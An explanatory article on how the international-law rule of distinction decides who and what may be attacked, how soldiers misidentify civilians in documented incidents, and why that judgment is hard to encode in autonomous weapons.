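# Encoding Battlefield Judgment of Who Is a Legitimate Target into Autonomous Weapons

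## What must an attacker decide about a person or object before striking?

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Its central rule on attacks is distinction, which allows a party to direct attacks only at combatants, fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Traditionally, a person applied this rule when choosing a target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, so someone must decide beforehand what it will treat as a target, and its sensors must then find that target. Lawyers, engineers and governments disagree about how much of a soldier's judgment anyone can build into such a weapon.

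States wrote the modern version of the rule into *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 48 obliges the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. Article 51 applies this duty to people and Article 52 applies it to objects. Article 49 defines an "attack" as any act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence, so a sentry who returns fire is attacking in the legal sense and must make the same distinctions.

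By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the treaty, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, but several military powers had not. The United States, Iran and Pakistan had signed without ratifying, and Israel, India and Turkey had not signed. Ratification matters less for the core rules, because they also bind states as customary law. The Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Definition of military objectives* describes the treaty's definition of a military objective as binding on all states, both in wars between states and in civil wars. Brian Egan, then legal adviser at the US State Department, accepted the same wording as customary law in a 2016 speech about conflicts with armed groups, which CCDCOE's *Military objectives* quotes.

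### Deciding about a person

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian organisation that states have charged with promoting international humanitarian law (IHL). The ICRC's casebook lists three kinds of people whom an attacker may target directly: combatants, fighters, and civilians who are directly participating in hostilities. An attacker may not directly target anyone else, even if that person was a lawful target a minute earlier.

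| Category | May an attacker strike? | Fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Combatant | Yes | Membership of the armed forces, except as medic or chaplain |
| Fighter | Yes | A continuing combat role in a non-state armed group |
| Civilian | No | Belonging to neither group above |
| Civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | Yes, while it lasts | A specific hostile act, now under way |
| Person hors de combat ("out of the fight") | No | Capture, a clear sign of surrender, or incapacity through wounds or sickness |

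A combatant is a lawful target regardless of what they are doing, so a soldier driving a fuel truck far behind the front may be attacked just like one firing a rifle. Article 44 requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack. Where the fighting makes that impossible, they must at least carry their arms openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see them deploying for it. A uniform is therefore good evidence that someone belongs to the armed forces, but a soldier out of uniform is still a lawful target because that status depends on membership.

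Armed groups in civil wars often have no uniforms, and their members do not hold the formal status of combatant. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) uses a person's role instead of formal membership. For targeting purposes, it counts people as members of an armed group only if they have a "continuous combat function", meaning that their continuing job is to take a direct part in the fighting. Somebody who only keeps the group's accounts would remain a civilian. The guidance is influential but not legally binding. The ICRC wrote it after five meetings between 2003 and 2008, each with 40 to 50 legal experts, and presents it as its own view, not as one the experts agreed on.

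Article 50 defines civilians as everyone who is not in the armed forces or in one of a few related groups, such as inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an invader. Because the definition is based on exclusion, it gives an observer no list of civilian features to look for. The attacker has to establish that a person is not a civilian, and if the attacker cannot, the person counts as one. Under the same article, a civilian population keeps its civilian character when non-civilians are present within it, so a few soldiers in a crowd do not make the crowd a target.

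Article 51 protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", so they can lose protection, but only temporarily. Deciding which acts qualify is difficult and has its own tests. The timing is somewhat clearer, at least in the ICRC's reading, which treats preparing for a specific hostile act and travelling to and from it as parts of the act. After that the person is protected again, although a court may still try them for what they did. A farmer who occasionally joins in fighting at night is therefore a lawful target on those nights and a protected civilian in his field the next morning. If he has a continuing combat role in an armed group, he is a lawful target in the field as well.

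Someone who was a lawful target can also become protected. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat. The protection ends if the person commits a hostile act or tries to escape. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, which defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they cannot comply with this law, points out that the treaty protects a wounded soldier only if the wound leaves the soldier unable to fight back. A badly injured soldier who keeps shooting is still a lawful target. Deciding what counts as a clear sign of surrender is a separate difficulty.

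Appearance is an unreliable guide to whether someone may be attacked. Under Article 42, nobody may shoot at a pilot parachuting from a stricken aircraft, but paratroopers have no such protection, and the two can look much the same from the ground. Carrying a weapon can also be misleading, because Article 65 lets civil defence workers, such as those who fight fires or run shelters, carry light arms to keep order or defend themselves without losing their protection.

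### Deciding about an object

Civilian objects, like civilians, are whatever is left over. Article 52 defines a military objective and makes everything else civilian. The test has two parts, and an object has to pass both. First, it must contribute effectively to the enemy's military action. Second, destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. The contribution can arise in four ways, for which the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, gives examples:

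- **Nature**: a tank or a military radar.
- **Location**: a hill, if holding it matters to the battle.
- **Purpose**, meaning intended future use: a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross.
- **Use**: a hotel that is temporarily housing troops.

Only the first of these is at all stable. The hotel becomes civilian again when the troops leave. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front, which is a military objective only while it is used that way. Purpose is harder still to judge, because it depends on what the enemy intends, and the evidence of intent varies from case to case. Even for a tank, the second half of the test depends on the circumstances at the time of the attack.

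When in doubt, the attacker must presume that a person is a civilian, and that a house, school, place of worship or similar building is not in military use. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the person or object is a lawful target.

An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. IHL permits attacks that the attacker knows will kill nearby civilians, provided that the attacker takes feasible precautions to limit the harm and does not expect it to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. This last requirement, called proportionality, is a separate judgment made after identifying a lawful target, because without one there is no military advantage to weigh against the harm.

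### Weapons that select their own targets

The definition of an autonomous weapon given above is close to the one that the ICRC and the US Defense Department use. The American version expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found no broadly agreed definition after more than a decade of talks in Geneva. Britain's defence ministry, for example, once reserved the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a standard so demanding that the ministry could say it neither had such weapons nor planned any. In 2026 the UN's expert group did settle on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons, which largely follows the American one but adds that the engagement results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think this is still too broad, because debris from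 an intercepted missile can also kill people. No treaty on these weapons exists yet. American and Russian opposition kept a UN arms conference from agreeing on a mandate to negotiate one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The broad definition is based on how the weapon comes to fire. After a person activates it, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio emissions. It applies force when the readings match a target profile, the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target. The profile might be the radar signature of one type of armoured vehicle together with its speed and direction. This process does not require artificial intelligence, but it means, as the ICRC stresses, that users do not choose the particular person or object the weapon will strike, and will probably not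 know in advance which it will be, or exactly where and when. When they activate the weapon, they have to judge the lawfulness of every possible strike, for the whole area and period in which it will be live.

A decision-support system is software that suggests or ranks targets for people but does not itself apply force, so it is not an autonomous weapon. It may strongly influence the decision, but a person still has a particular target to decide about. By the ICRC's definition, a missile that steers itself towards a target someone has already picked is not autonomous either.

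Weapons that fit the broad definition have existed for decades. The simplest is the landmine. An anti-personnel mine's entire target profile is the presence, nearness or contact of a person, which sets it off. Most navies have close-in guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles so quickly that the crew has little time to do more than supervise. Anti-radiation missiles home in on the radio emissions of enemy radars. Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears, can select the target themselves.

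Armed forces have mostly used such weapons in ways that keep the legal question easy. According to the ICRC, the usual targets are missiles, radars and warships, all military by nature. Most of the weapons operate where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and almost all are watched by an operator who can intervene. Under those conditions, the sensor reading is a good guide to whether the target is lawful. Something flying at a warship at missile speed is very probably a missile, and a missile is a military objective regardless of anyone's intent. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* goes further and treats distinguishing enemy equipment from civilian objects as, in most cases, a simple matter of object recognition. It concedes that an anti-tank weapon may strike heavy construction vehicles if any are nearby. That concession seems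 to matter more than the paper allows, because the weapon cannot keep bulldozers out of the area and the commander must do so.

Armies laid mines with far fewer restrictions than they placed on other autonomous weapons. They used them against people and in places where civilians later walked, and the harm led many states to ban anti-personnel mines by treaty in 1997. The ICRC is concerned that the limits on other autonomous weapons are now loosening as developers add swarming, bring AI into targeting and widen the range of targets.

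### A man digging beside a road

Suppose that a drone's camera shows a man digging beside a road at night, in a country where an armed group plants bombs along the roads. To decide whether he is a lawful target, an attacker would need to know:

- **Who he is.** If he is a soldier, or has a continuing combat role in the armed group, he may be a lawful target even if he is digging a drain.
- **What the hole is for.** He may be burying a bomb, but he may equally be laying a water pipe or hiding his savings.
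- **If there is a bomb, whether he is putting it in or taking it out.** Finding and marking dangerous areas is one of the civil defence tasks that Article 61 lists. So are emergency repairs to public utilities and emergency burial of the dead, both of which also involve digging. People doing this work for a civil defence organisation, or in answer to an appeal from the authorities, have special protection.
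- **On whose behalf he is acting.** The ICRC compares a civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them with one who steals them to help the enemy. Only the second is taking a direct part in hostilities, though both carry the same crates. A bomb meant for a neighbour in a land dispute raises the same problem.
- **What stage he has reached.** If he is a civilian planting a bomb for the group, he is a lawful target while he digs and while he walks home afterwards, but not at breakfast.
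- **Whether he can still fight, and wants to.** He may be wounded, or he may have seen the drone and put up his hands.
- **Who else is close by**, for instance in the house across the road.
- **Whether all this will still be true when the munition arrives.**

A soldier watching someone with a shovel on a screen could wait, call for another camera angle or ask a patrol what it knows about the road. The user of an autonomous weapon would have had to decide, when activating it, whether anyone who might later come there with a shovel would be a legitimate target.

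## How do soldiers tell fighters from civilians, and how often are they wrong?

Soldiers rarely work through the law of distinction when they decide whether to fire. They follow rules of engagement, the orders that tell a state's forces when, where and against whom they may use force. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) found no reference to international humanitarian law (IHL) in a transcript of about five hours of talk surrounding an American air strike in Afghanistan, although the crews often mentioned their rules of engagement. Such rules reflect political and military aims as well as IHL, so a commander may use them to forbid attacks that the law would allow. The US holds that any strike within its rules is lawful, but other states do not have to accept that.

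The enemy largely determines how much the rules leave to a soldier's judgment. Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties for the US military for more than a decade, compares two wars in Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013). During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American troops mostly faced an army that wore uniforms, used recognisable equipment and usually stayed away from civilian areas. In Afghanistan their opponents wore no uniforms and hid among the population. Troops there relied more on self-defence, firing at people who seemed to be attacking or about to attack. The US Marine Corps lawyer Krebsbach (2017) observes in *Totality of the Circumstances* that such an enemy can be harder to identify than to defeat.

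American rules distinguish a hostile act, which is an attack already under way, from hostile intent, which is the threat of an imminent one. Judging hostile intent therefore means predicting what someone will do. The rules in force in Afghanistan, which Holder quotes, added that imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". On that reading, a person could show hostile intent hours before any attack. Troops also needed positive identification, defined as reasonable certainty that the target was legitimate.

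In self-defence, troops judge hostile intent, meaning whether someone is about to attack them, and they may have only seconds to do it. This test does not match the legal distinction between fighters and civilians. A sleeping fighter is a lawful target even though he threatens nobody. A civilian driver whose brakes fail near a checkpoint may seem to be attacking, but he is taking no part in hostilities.

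### Reading behaviour

Soldiers infer a person's intent from weapons, clothing, movement, location, companions, reactions to warnings and the time of day. None of these cues has a fixed meaning. The anthropologist Suchman (2016) argues in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* that soldiers always have to interpret their orders in the situation at hand, using knowledge that the orders do not contain.

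A man with a rifle is very probably a soldier in a town where only soldiers carry them, but in a valley where many farmers own one to protect their animals, most men with rifles are farmers. An observer there needs other evidence, such as whether the man has just come from the direction of shooting. Even firing a weapon can be innocent. In July 2002 the crew of an American gunship saw gunfire from the ground at Deh Rawud in Afghanistan and attacked in self-defence. The people below were a wedding party, and guests at Afghan weddings often shoot into the air.

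Knowledge of local customs helps soldiers identify civilians, but it can also mislead them. CNA (2018), a research organisation that studies operations for the US military, describes an attack in Kunar province in May 2011. Soldiers at a mountain observation post had been attacked every day for a week and expected another attack that day. They saw people who appeared to be digging and moving rocks on the next ridge, near a position from which fighters had attacked them before. One person seemed to have a weapon slung over their back. None wore the headscarf that Afghan women traditionally wear, so the soldiers took them all for men. Their commander judged the threat imminent and approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four. The girls, aged 6 to 17, had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves, an exception to the custom that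 the soldiers had not considered.

Troops can reduce such errors by watching a place long enough to learn its "pattern of life", meaning what people there normally do, where and when. If girls cut grass on a ridge every morning, a group there with tools is unremarkable, while an empty market may be a warning if it is normally busy at that hour. CNA reports that the NATO-led force in Afghanistan gave this kind of observation a higher priority from 2009. However, a recorded pattern describes only the place and season in which troops observed it, and it helps little with strangers who are passing through.

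Armed forces have also used patterns of behaviour to pick out targets. In "signature strikes", which Suchman mentions, analysts worked out which behaviour was typical of terrorists and looked for people who matched it. Unlike a baseline of normal life, which gives troops reasons to hold fire, a signature gives them reasons to shoot, and innocent routines may also fit it. Small Wars Journal's *Operational Errors and Civilian Casualties* (2025) lists reliance on pattern-based targeting among the practices that undermined the protection of Afghan civilians.

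Local people can often judge a situation better than foreigners can. In February 2010, minutes after a firefight, American snipers shot a man who had climbed out of a ditch holding something that looked like a weapon. The Afghan police with them realised he was a local farmer only after he was dead. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found that operations with Afghan partners tended to cause fewer civilian casualties than those by international forces alone.

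Soldiers at a checkpoint can test a driver's intent by warning him to stop, using flares or dazzling lasers, and watching what he does. A driver who keeps coming may be a suicide bomber, but he may also be distracted or unsure what the signal means. In Iraq, soldiers firing on approaching vehicles at checkpoints and around convoys caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, published in 2022, adds that troops tended to fire at perceived threats much farther away than self-defence required. Drivers therefore had less time to show they were harmless.

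### The Uruzgan convoy, 2010

The best-documented error of this kind began before dawn on 21 February 2010, when American special forces landed near a village in Uruzgan province with about 30 Afghan soldiers and police to look for a Taliban bomb factory. The village was deserted, and in intercepted radio calls Taliban fighters were told to prepare for an attack. A few miles to the north, the crew of an American gunship noticed vehicles driving towards the village. Holder reconstructs what followed from the transcripts attached to the military's 2,000-page investigation.

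Shortly before 5 a.m., the controller who directed aircraft for the ground team called the vehicles "bad" and said the team would have to work on getting enough to attack them. The only link between the vehicles and the radio calls was that both were in the area. The controller first asked the gunship to fire between the vehicles and the troops, to block the way without hitting anyone. He dropped this plan when the gunship's crew suggested that a Predator drone, which had a better camera, might be able to identify weapons, which would allow a direct strike. The drone's crew, in Nevada, therefore set out to find weapons on people everyone already took for Taliban.

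The crew did not see any weapons at first. At 5:29 the camera operator remarked on a cold spot on the passengers' chests, and the pilot said that these people wrapped their weapons in their clothes so that they couldn't be identified. About an hour later, the crew and a team of image analysts in Florida agreed they could see two rifles. By the end they had counted three, but there were no weapons in the vehicles.

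The analysts had also reported a child at 5:37. The crew objected that children would not be out at that hour and complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles. Two hours later, the pilot told the controller that the analysts now counted 21 "military-aged males" and "two possible children". The controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. Within two minutes the crew, the analysts and the controller had settled on "adolescents", although nothing on the ground had changed in that time. The controller remarked that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

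The Americans also held the vehicles' movements against the passengers, whichever way they drove. While the vehicles were heading towards the troops, the controller thought the passengers were preparing an attack. When the vehicles turned away to the west, the Americans decided that they were trying to outflank the troops. When the passengers stopped to pray, the pilot took that as further proof that they were Taliban.

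At about 8:45, two helicopters destroyed the vehicles. By then the vehicles were 21 km from the village, according to Holder, and about 12 km from the troops, according to CNA. The pilots stopped firing when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear. The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted. They were crossing Taliban territory in the dark and in a group because they thought that was safer. Village elders counted 23 dead, while the American investigators identified 15 or 16.

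Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the drone crew had reported inaccurately and ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also criticised the command posts for not giving the ground commander evidence that the vehicles were no threat, according to *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), a summary by DVIDS, the US military's own news service. The NATO commander, General Stanley McChrystal, reprimanded four officers and admonished two. McHale did not find that the strike had broken IHL or the rules of engagement.

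Holder thinks this explanation misses the main problem. In his view, the crew concentrated on finding the things that the rules required, and so never asked whether the passengers might not be fighters. He does not accuse them of knowingly calling civilians fighters. The transcript gives him some support, because the analysts in Florida, whom nobody accused of being eager to attack, agreed with two false sightings of rifles and with the word "adolescents". CNA's account, in which the ground force did not know that the analysts had reported children, also seems incomplete, because the pilot did pass on the "two possible children" and the controller promised to tell the commander. But this is one case, and Holder concedes that he cannot show how common such reasoning is. No other drone crew's conversations during a live operation have become public, so outsiders cannot tell whether crews talk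 in the same way before strikes that do hit fighters.

### Innocent behaviour that looked hostile

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Kabul, a drone crew followed a car whose driver they believed was working for the local branch of Islamic State and carrying explosives. According to the military's later investigation, cited in *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024), the watchers saw someone load a package "gingerly" into the car, the car stop at a Taliban checkpoint, and someone open a gate and shut it behind the car. They read each of these as part of a plot. The driver was an aid worker for an American charity who was arriving home, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

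The US Air Force's Inspector General concluded that a lack of high-resolution video had played a part (Marguiles, 2025, *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*). Sharper video might have revealed the children, but it would not have shown why someone shut the gate, which most households do for ordinary reasons.

In September 2015, American analysts watched a house in Mosul, Iraq, that they believed was an Islamic State coordination centre. They saw up to seven men outside, some of whom opened and closed a gate for arriving vehicles, and took this as a sign of "access control". They saw no weapons but discounted this because Islamic State fighters avoided displaying them. The strike hit two family homes and killed four civilians. The Uruzgan crew had explained the absence of visible weapons in the same way. If observers treat both visible weapons and their absence as signs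 of a fighter, they cannot use weapons to distinguish fighters from civilians.

In November 2016, an American task force looking for an explosives factory near Raqqa, Syria, misread the effects of its own strike as confirmation that it had found one. Its operators had seen white bags in a walled compound and taken them for ammonium nitrate. When they struck a truck that had left the compound, they saw what looked like a second explosion, as if the cargo had blown up. On that evidence they obtained approval to strike three buildings. Reviewers later found no ammonium nitrate and no second explosion. The blast had reflected off a nearby building, and the supposed factory had more likely been a cotton gin. The military accepted that two civilians had died.

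### Stress and expectation

Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* collects psychological findings that noise, heat, lack of sleep and time pressure make such errors more likely by impairing the kinds of thinking soldiers need. Stress, especially fear of injury, has the worst effects. It narrows attention, weakens short-term memory and leads people to decide without checking the consequences. A gunner who expects to see the enemy also tends to notice the features of an unknown vehicle that match an enemy's.

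Holding a weapon may itself distort what a person sees. In experiments by the psychologists Jessica Witt and James Brockmole, which Trabucco and Heller quote, people who had a gun to use were more likely to classify objects in other people's hands as guns, and to raise their own weapon in response. The experiments show the direction of the error but not how often patrols make it, because people in a laboratory don't expect to be shot, and real patrols can sometimes wait or ask for help.

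Soldiers can make these mistakes without being afraid. The Uruzgan drone crew were in Nevada, in no danger, and had more than three hours to watch. In Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011, drone attacks were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as attacks by crewed aircraft, according to CNA's *Drone Strikes in Pakistan*. Their missions may have differed, so the comparison does not prove that drone crews were worse at identifying people, but it suggests that distance and a good camera are not enough to prevent these mistakes.

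Friendly fire is useful evidence about misidentification because soldiers have strong reasons to avoid killing their own side and have markings, radios and maps to help them. Near Basra in March 2003, two American pilots saw orange on a convoy and wondered whether it was a recognition panel of the kind allied vehicles carried. Their controller told them there were no friendly forces nearby. The pilots then decided that the orange objects were rockets, which they had been expecting to find, and attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four.

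### How much harm comes from misidentification?

Civilians die in attacks mainly because they are near a real target or because the attackers mistake them for the target. CNA's analysts examined military records, along with press and civil-society reports, and found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian harm in Afghanistan. American commanders there had long assumed that nearly all of it came from strikes on real targets. The analysts have since studied about 2,000 incidents from several wars, and they divide misidentification into two types. In a misperception, a person's appearance or behaviour makes him look like a threat, as in Kunar. In a misassociation, the attackers have correct information about a real enemy but attach it to the wrong person or place.

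Studies of other campaigns give very different figures.

| Measure | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US-caused civilian casualties due to misidentification | Afghanistan (CNA) | About 50% |
| Share of incidents involving misidentification, by the US military's own assessments | Air strikes in Iraq and Syria, 2014–2018 (Hathaway and Khan) | 4% |
| Share of incidents with misidentification as a major factor, at sites that reporters visited | The same air campaign (Hathaway and Khan) | 17% |
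| Share of US casualties due to friendly fire | Gulf War, 1991 (Trabucco and Heller) | 24% |
| Share of US casualties due to friendly fire | Iraq, 2003 (CNA) | 17% (19 of 109) |

The 4% comes from more than 1,300 confidential assessments that Azmat Khan, a journalist and the article's co-author, obtained by suing the Defense Department. The military had accepted only about 200 of these reports of civilian harm as credible, so 4% is roughly eight incidents. The 17% comes from Khan's own investigations at the sites of 60 accepted incidents and about three dozen that the military had rejected or not yet assessed. The incidents in that 17% accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because the military's assessors often relied on video from the strike, and sometimes the unit responsible investigated itself. If a crew believed it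 was killing fighters and the video showed only men falling, the assessors had little reason to record a mistake.

Even 17% is far below CNA's figure for Afghanistan, but both may be right. The Afghan figure covers gunfire by ground troops as well as air strikes, and includes many split-second decisions in self-defence. The campaign in Iraq and Syria was an air war, in which bombing buildings with unseen families inside was a larger problem. At the sites Khan visited, failure to detect civilians was a factor in 37% of the accepted cases.

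Human performance also changes with orders and training. After the force in Afghanistan tightened its guidance and training in 2009, the civilian harm it caused fell by 20% within a year, according to CNA, and Lewis found no sign that the change had hindered the mission or made the force's own troops less safe. Anyone giving a single figure for "human accuracy" would therefore have to specify which humans it describes and what orders they were under.

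### Why nobody knows the human error rate

Trabucco and Heller cite the Afghan figure of nearly half when they question whether soldiers can reliably obey the law. The figure doesn't support that doubt, because it measures the share of harm caused by misidentification, not how often soldiers misidentify people. An extremely careful army that killed two civilians in a year, one of them through misidentification, would have a share of 50%. Friendly-fire percentages have a similar weakness, because they rise when the enemy inflicts fewer losses, even if soldiers make no more mistakes.

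CNA also calculates the share of strikes that harm civilians. This is closer to an error rate, and it helps show when an operation is becoming more dangerous to civilians. But it counts strikes that harm bystanders as well as those that hit misidentified people, and it leaves out everyone troops considered attacking but spared.

That omission can greatly change the result. Suppose two patrols each shoot 100 people, 95 of them fighters and 5 of them civilians. Both patrols are wrong in 5% of their shootings. But if the first patrol encountered 105 civilians and the second encountered 10,000, the first shot almost 5% of the civilians it encountered and the second shot 0.05%, nearly a hundred times less. A full comparison would also need the number of fighters each patrol wrongly let go, because a patrol could avoid shooting civilians by never firing at all.

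Armed forces do not systematically record correct decisions to hold fire, so there is no agreed rate of human error in telling fighters from civilians to compare a machine with. Calculating one would require knowing whom troops considered attacking but left alone, and who those people really were. Stored drone video could show some of these cases, but someone would usually have to go to the village and ask who the people were.

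## Why is that judgment hard to write down as rules?

A soldier can judge a person correctly without being able to explain which signs settled the matter. An autonomous weapon works only if somebody describes its targets in advance, and critics argue that nobody can write a description that matches the law of distinction. Their case rests on four claims:

- Lawyers disagree about the tests that the weapon would have to apply.
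- The tests depend on what people intend and what their acts will cause, which a sensor cannot measure.
- People leave the fight in ways that are easy to misread, such as raising their hands or collapsing.
- The circumstances that can change the answer are too varied for anyone to list.

These claims do not all support the same conclusion. If lawyers merely disagree, then nobody has specified the judgment yet, and states could change that by agreeing on a test. But if the relevant circumstances are endless, no agreement between states would make a complete specification possible. It is easy to infer this second, stronger conclusion from evidence that supports only the first.

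### One driver, two legal tests

Under Additional Protocol I, civilians lose their protection while they take a "direct part in hostilities", but no treaty defines the phrase. The ICRC's 2009 guidance offers three criteria, and a civilian's act must meet all of them:

- **Threshold of harm.** The act must be likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
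- **Direct causation.** The act must bring about the harm in one causal step, or be an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does.
- **Belligerent nexus**, meaning a link to the conflict. The purpose of the act must be to support one party by harming another.

Even slight military harm meets the threshold, so clearing the enemy's mines or wiretapping its high command is enough. The requirement of direct causation excludes far more, including much of the work that keeps an army fighting. Somebody who plants a roadside bomb is taking a direct part in hostilities, but somebody who assembles it in a workshop is not. Neither is a civilian who cooks for troops at the front, even if the troops could not fight without the food. One of several lookouts at an ambush is taking a direct part, even if the ambush would have worked without him.

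The US Defense Department does not use these criteria. In its *Law of War Manual* (December 2016 edition, quoted by Krebsbach), it also counts acts that substantially help an enemy to "sustain combat operations". It lists considerations that "may be relevant": how much harm the act does, how closely it is connected to the fighting, its purpose, how much it matters to the war effort, and whether armed forces traditionally do such work themselves. Other considerations may count too, and the department does not say how much weight any of them should get. Krebsbach largely defends this approach and wants decision-makers to judge the "totality of the circumstances".

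The two approaches can be compared on an example from the ICRC's guidance, a truck driver who delivers ammunition.

| The driver | ICRC criteria | US considerations |
|---|---|---|
| A civilian taking ammunition to a firing position at the front | Almost certainly a lawful target | Almost certainly a lawful target |
| A civilian taking ammunition from a factory to a port | Protected | Unclear |
| A civilian who regularly delivers to the front, at home between trips | Protected | Lawful target until he stops for good |
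| A member of an armed group who only moves supplies between depots | Protected, as a civilian | Lawful target at any time |

The American answer for the trip to the port is unclear. Armies traditionally move their own ammunition, which is a reason to treat the driver as a target, but he is far from the fighting and not supporting any particular operation. Krebsbach discusses a similar case, a contractor who drives troops, and concludes only that the contractor may be a target if he is taking them straight into combat and may not be if he is far from any fighting.

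The ammunition truck is a lawful target even in the ICRC's view, so an attacker may bomb it on its way to the port, but must count the driver as a civilian when judging whether the expected harm is excessive. Nobody may shoot the driver while he is having lunch away from the truck.

The ICRC defends its narrow test by arguing that a wider one would expose much of the population to attack, because so many people contribute to a war in some way. It also doubts that troops could reliably tell whether someone who fought last week means to fight again. Krebsbach objects that, under the narrow test, an attacker may kill an army's supply clerk at any time but must spare a clerk who does the same job for an armed group. He admits that the wider test could also put his own side at risk, since an American civilian who helps plan operations at a military headquarters could become a lawful target on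 the way to work or asleep at home.

The judgment may still be possible to specify despite this dispute. A state already chooses a test for its soldiers and could choose one for its weapons, although allies who bought the same weapon might then need different software. But if the chosen test is an open-ended list of unweighted considerations, a programmer would have to add the weights before the software could use it to make a decision. The ICRC's criteria are closer to a rule, but the ICRC warns that its examples "cannot replace a careful assessment" of the circumstances.

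### Facts that are not in the picture

On the road, a truck taking ammunition to the front may look exactly like one taking it to the port, but the legal difference depends on where the ammunition will go next. Similarly, the ICRC considers a civilian who loads bombs onto an aircraft for an attack to be taking a direct part in hostilities, even if the crew will not fly until the next day and will choose the target in the air. A civilian who does the same work is not taking a direct part if the aircraft is only moving the bombs to another storehouse.

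The link to the conflict can be even harder to observe. In an ICRC example, a thief who steals an army's weapons causes the same loss whether he plans to sell them or give them to the enemy, so the harm and its cause do not show whether he is a lawful target or a matter for the police.

Even open violence does not always make a civilian a legitimate target. A villager who shoots at soldiers to stop them from looting his house or murdering his family is defending himself against a crime, so he keeps his protection from attack. Refugees who block a road may hold up an army's advance without taking part in hostilities, but the same crowd may be taking part if it blocks the road to help insurgents escape.

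Under the ICRC's test, an attacker must use "objectively verifiable factors" to decide whether a civilian's act can reasonably be seen as designed to help one side by harming the other. The test concerns the act's objective purpose, which need not match the civilian's state of mind. A civilian whom an armed group forces to fight may lose his protection even though he wants no part in the war, but a driver who doesn't know his truck carries a remote-controlled bomb stays protected. The test is less demanding than some critics suggest. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* quotes Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello, who argued that telling combatants from noncombatants often requires an observer to attribute mental states such as intentions.

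An observer therefore does not need to know how the weapons thief feels about the war. It may be enough to know who is waiting for the crates, which an informant or an intercepted phone call could reveal but the video does not show. A programmer could easily write "attack only if the thief is supplying the enemy", but the weapon would lack the evidence to tell whether he was. A pilot with only the same video would lack that evidence too, but could hold fire and ask someone.

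### Surrender and wounds

An attacker must spare anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, but states have never agreed on a single way to express that intention. They disagree even about the white flag. According to the ICRC, which draws on work by the lawyer Russell Buchan, Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic regard it as a sign of surrender, while Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States regard it as a request to talk.

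Gestures can also be ambiguous. A soldier putting down a rifle to raise his hands makes some of the same movements as one about to lift it and fire. The ICRC, citing the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), concludes that a weapon using a general target profile cannot reliably distinguish the two, and that only humans can judge the context.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, by Nathan Wood, disputes this. The law protects those who express their surrender *clearly*, so the burden is on them, and nobody has to guess their intentions. Recognised signals include laying down arms and raising hands, showing a white flag, calling out, waggling an aircraft's wings, and lowering a ship's flag. Soldiers who surrender must also stop fighting, so one who shouts "I surrender" while still firing gains no protection. Wood thinks machines can recognise such patterns,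 and cites reports that some South Korean sentry guns can demand surrender aloud and recognise several signs of it.

Wood is right that the law does not require mind-reading here, and the usual signals of surrender are few enough to list. States could also agree on what the white flag means. But a list of signals works only if both sides know it. A soldier facing a human enemy can see that one gesture has failed and try another, but a soldier facing a drone may not know which gestures its software recognises, or even that it is watching. A soldier with a broken arm may be unable to make the standard gesture. If the software accepts only perfect examples of each signal, it will miss people whose surrender would be obvious to a human.

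Wounded soldiers do not have to signal that they can no longer defend themselves, and their condition may show in almost any way. The ICRC mentions soldiers who lie unconscious, gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards the enemy's line to surrender and get medical help. But a healthy soldier may also lie still in an ambush or move towards the enemy's line to attack.

Wood answers that the law requires different knowledge of different attackers. It forbids attacks on people whom the attacker *should* recognise as out of the fight, given the information reasonably available. Infantry clearing a trench can hear the screams and look at each person before firing, but the law does not expect this of the crew of a fast aircraft attacking the same trench, who can do neither. A weapon that cannot recognise most wounds might therefore be lawful where an air strike would be.

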